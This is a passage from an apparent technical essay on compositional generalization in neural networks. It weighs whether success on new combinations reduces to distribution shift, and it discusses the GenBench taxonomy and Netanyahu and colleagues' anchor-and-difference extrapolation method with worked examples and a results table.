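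However, the main thing to explain is why a model fails on some new combinations and not on others, which is a question about the loss. The training distribution p helps answer it because training on p produced f. The test distribution q doesn't help, because a model that would call a blue triangle a "blue square" has that defect whether or not it is ever tested on one.

For a given task and kind of network, though, a larger divergence may well predict lower accuracy. The task has to be specified because, in Keysers and colleagues' experiments, networks stayed close to 100% accuracy up to a compound divergence of around 0.2 on SCAN but not on CFQ. Keysers and colleagues point out that CFQ is the more complex task, with 443 rules against SCAN's 38.

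### A score and the ability behind it

On the strongest reading, compositional ability is just success on new combinations. This view has some appeal because researchers mostly judge a model by what it does, and a user whose model is right about every new combination has little reason to complain.

Hadley's work also suggests a way to measure systematicity with a held-out test. A *strongly systematic* learner can handle a word in a position where that word never appeared in training. For example, it can process "Mathilde knows Sigurd and Sigurd knows Olav" even though "Mathilde" was never the subject of a training sentence. A significant share of the possible pairings of words and positions must also be missing from training, because people learn grammar from very incomplete data. Wold and colleagues conclude that the ordinary networks in their study fall short of this standard because they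 need a lot of variety in training.

Fodor and Pylyshyn instead asked how a mind represents thoughts so that anyone able to think one can also think related ones. Suppose a network has unconnected units for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". If the second sentence were held out for testing and someone had already wired in its unit, the network would pass the test. It would not be systematic in their sense, because nothing about the first unit explains why the network has the second.

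A single held-out score is also narrow evidence. If a model gets blue triangles right after training on the other eight kinds, that doesn't show that the same learner would have got green squares right if those had been held out instead. Keysers and colleagues similarly point out that tuning a network's settings on validation data that resemble the test shows whether an architecture can be made to generalize in one particular way, but not how its models would perform on a test distribution that nobody knew in advance.

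A defender of the reduction can accept this and define the ability more broadly, as success under every shift that keeps the parts familiar and leaves the answer determined. This much better definition rules out the network with the two unconnected units, which would fail on the next pair of sentences. But it still relies on the notion of composition that the reduction was supposed to do without, because it uses parts to pick out the relevant shifts. The probabilities p and q don't determine what the parts are, as the grid of pictures numbered 1 to 9 showed.

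**Behaviour and representation.** Researchers often distinguish compositional behaviour from *compositional representation*, which means having internal states with a suitable structure. Moisio and colleagues take this distinction from McCurdy and colleagues' 2024 survey of researchers' views. Wold and colleagues use a definition from the same survey, under which a model behaves compositionally if, when it is right about the parts, it is also right about the whole. Most of the survey's respondents accepted this definition.

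Because the definition is a conditional, a model can satisfy it without having learned to combine anything. A model that has memorized all nine cells of the grid satisfies it because it gets everything right. A model that gets every part wrong also satisfies it, because it never meets the condition.

Representation can't replace behaviour either. Moisio and colleagues cite several studies in which networks had compositional representations but failed to behave compositionally. Similarly, the features of Uselis and colleagues' image networks often revealed colour and shape even when accuracy on unseen pairs was poor. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compositional representation is necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. The studies support "not sufficient", but supporting "necessary" would require showing that no network behaves compositionally without such a representation.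 The answer would depend on how much behaviour the test covers, since a network can handle a nine-cell grid by memorizing every cell.

One practical objection to caring about representation is that well-structured internal states are of little use if the model gives wrong answers. The structure is also difficult to measure. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, points out that researchers usually study networks through their performance and seldom measure the internal representations directly. One common method is *probing*, which trains a small model to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal states. If the probe succeeds, that is some evidence that the internal states contain the information, but the network might not use it. Conklin also cites work in which no existing measure of internal structure could predict a model's behaviour.

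The objection is fair when the task is known, and anyone choosing a model for such a task should look at its answers. Representation becomes useful when the task isn't fully known. A test can cover only some of the new combinations a model will meet, so we need a reason to expect success on the rest. Li's condition on internal codes, if met, guarantees correct answers on untested inputs. A test score supports a similar expectation only if the untested combinations resemble the tested ones.

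Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers have a further reason to examine a network's internal workings. *The AI Compositionality Debate* describes their position as a dilemma for neural networks. Either networks lack representations with discrete, meaningful constituents, and so cannot model systematic thought, or they behave correctly because they implement a symbolic system. Good performance on held-out data fits the second possibility, so it would not refute this position. Settling the dispute requires finding out how the network produces its answers.

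### Two axes in the GenBench taxonomy

GenBench, Hupkes and colleagues' scheme for classifying experiments on generalization, records the ability being tested and the distribution shift on two of its five axes. One axis gives the type of generalization a test is meant to capture: compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, or robustness to misleading patterns in the training data. The other gives how the distributions differ. In covariate shift only p(x) changes, in what they call *label shift* only p(y | x) changes, and in *full shift* both do. Two further categories cover experiments with several shifts and experiments whose designers assumed a shift without checking it.

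A single axis wouldn't work, because tests of very different abilities can involve the same kind of shift:

| Test | What it is meant to capture | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, with familiar words and phrases in new positions | compositional generalization | covariate |
| HANS, with pairs of sentences on which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer | robustness | covariate |
| Product reviews, with reviews of products that are new to the model | generalization across domains | covariate |

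The equations for covariate shift are the same in each row. COGS is compositional because its new inputs consist of elements the model has already learned, but the equations have no term for these elements. Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalization as recombining learned elements to map a new input to its correct output.

The vast majority of the 619 experiments in their review involved covariate shift, so it is hard to tell from that label alone which ability an experiment tested. The type of data is more informative, since most compositional experiments used entirely artificial data, compared with only 11% of experiments overall. One likely reason is that researchers can measure a difference between two collections of text without knowing what the parts are, but they need to know the parts to hold out combinations of them. Wold and colleagues say that such detailed information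 is generally unavailable for real text.

The type of shift can also depend on how we describe the input. In a software review, "it doesn't run" is a complaint, but in a mascara review it may be praise. If the input is only the phrase, moving from software reviews to mascara reviews changes its correct label, which is label shift. If the input also names the product, the same move is a covariate shift, because "mascara: it doesn't run" always has the same correct label. Hupkes and colleagues don't recommend a single description, and they note that researchers often convert other shifts into covariate shift because it is easier to handle.

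GenBench excludes the random split of CFQ. Hupkes and colleagues list "no shift" as a possible relation between two distributions but set it aside because high scores on random splits have often failed to predict success elsewhere. That is a reasonable limit for a review, but it means that their claim that all tests involve a shift reflects which tests they chose to include. They mention that most work on how models inflect words still uses random splits.

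### Turning a shift into a new combination

Netanyahu and colleagues reverse the reduction by turning some shift problems into composition problems, as when 12 became 9 plus 3. They call the familiar starting point, here 9, the *anchor*.

Suppose training contains three inputs, 1, 2 and 3, with outputs 2, 4 and 8, and the test input is 4. As a number, 4 is outside the training support. Now describe every input by an anchor and a difference:

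| Anchor | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (input −1) | (input 0) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | (input 0) | 2 | 4 | 8 | (input 4) |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | (input 4) | (input 5) |

The cells with plain numbers are the training data, where each output now appears once for every way of reaching its input. The cells in brackets are missing from training. The input 4 is 3 + 1, and the anchor 3 and the difference +1 both occur in training, but never together. If the table has rank one, like the table of surfaces and lamps, the row for 3 is twice the row for 2 and four times the row for 1. The output for 4 is then 2 × 8 = 16, and the output for 5 is 4 × 8 = 32. A model that doubles its output at each step would give the same answers.

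The method fails for 6 because reaching it from 3, the largest anchor, takes a difference of +3, and no two training inputs are that far apart. If the training inputs fill a range, the largest difference seen in training is the width of that range, so the method can reach one width beyond either end. For example, a model trained on inputs from 20 to 40 can make predictions for inputs from 0 to 60. Netanyahu and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments.

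It can also fail for 4. The rule n² − n + 2 produces 2, 4 and 8 for the three training inputs, just as doubling does, but its next value is 14. If this is the true rule, a rank-one model fits every training cell and still gets the test cell wrong. A more flexible model could represent the quadratic rule as a sum of three products, each multiplying a function of the anchor by a function of the difference. But any table with three rows can be written this way, so a model that flexible could fill the empty cells with anything. Rewriting the input turns extrapolation into filling in a missing cell, and the learner still needs an assumption to do that.

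Netanyahu and colleagues found that their method worked well on periodic functions and much less well on polynomials. A sine wave needs only two products, since

$$\sin(a + d) = \sin a \cos d + \cos a \sin d$$

They attribute the difference to symmetries that give periodic functions a low rank. That can't be the whole explanation, because a polynomial of degree k also has an exact form with k + 1 products. Perhaps some of those products contribute so little within the training range that a network learns them badly, and the errors then grow outside that range.

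The method also needs inputs that can be subtracted meaningfully. This is easy for numbers and positions, but it is less clear what subtracting one photograph from another, or "cat" from "dog", should produce. Netanyahu and colleagues used coordinates from the simulator for the robot tasks, and first reduced each object scan to a short list of numbers.

Their experiments also separate the effect of rewriting the input from the effect of the low-rank assumption. They compared an ordinary network, an ordinary network given anchors and differences, and a bilinear model given the same anchors and differences. In the pushing task, for example, a simulated robot learned to push an object to goals on one side of a table and then had to push it to goals on the other. The results table shows the average error on inputs outside the training range.

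| Task | Ordinary network | Anchors and differences, ordinary network | Anchors and differences, bilinear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to grasp a mug | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Pushing an object to a goal | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking a ball of unfamiliar mass | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Moving a ball with a robot hand | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

Describing the problem as recombination helped the ordinary network on only two tasks. The large and consistent gains came with the bilinear model, whose structure limits how an anchor and a difference can interact. In goal reaching, an easier task, a linear model did as well as the bilinear one.

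These results count against the view that distribution shift is the more basic idea. Importance weighting, the standard tool for covariate shift, doesn't help when a combination is missing from the training data. But in these tasks, a tool for missing combinations solved problems that researchers would normally call extrapolation. If a reduction is supposed to let people solve one problem with the methods for another, reducing distribution shift to composition works better than the reverse.

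Not every distribution shift reduces to composition, either. If red circles become more common at test time, no combination is missing from training, and the trainer needs to reweight the examples. If the naming rule changes between training and testing, the training labels are a poor guide to the correct test labels, however one describes the inputs. When purple and pentagons are both new, a purple pentagon can be treated as a new combination only if purple and five-sided shapes can be derived from the colours and shapes seen in training.
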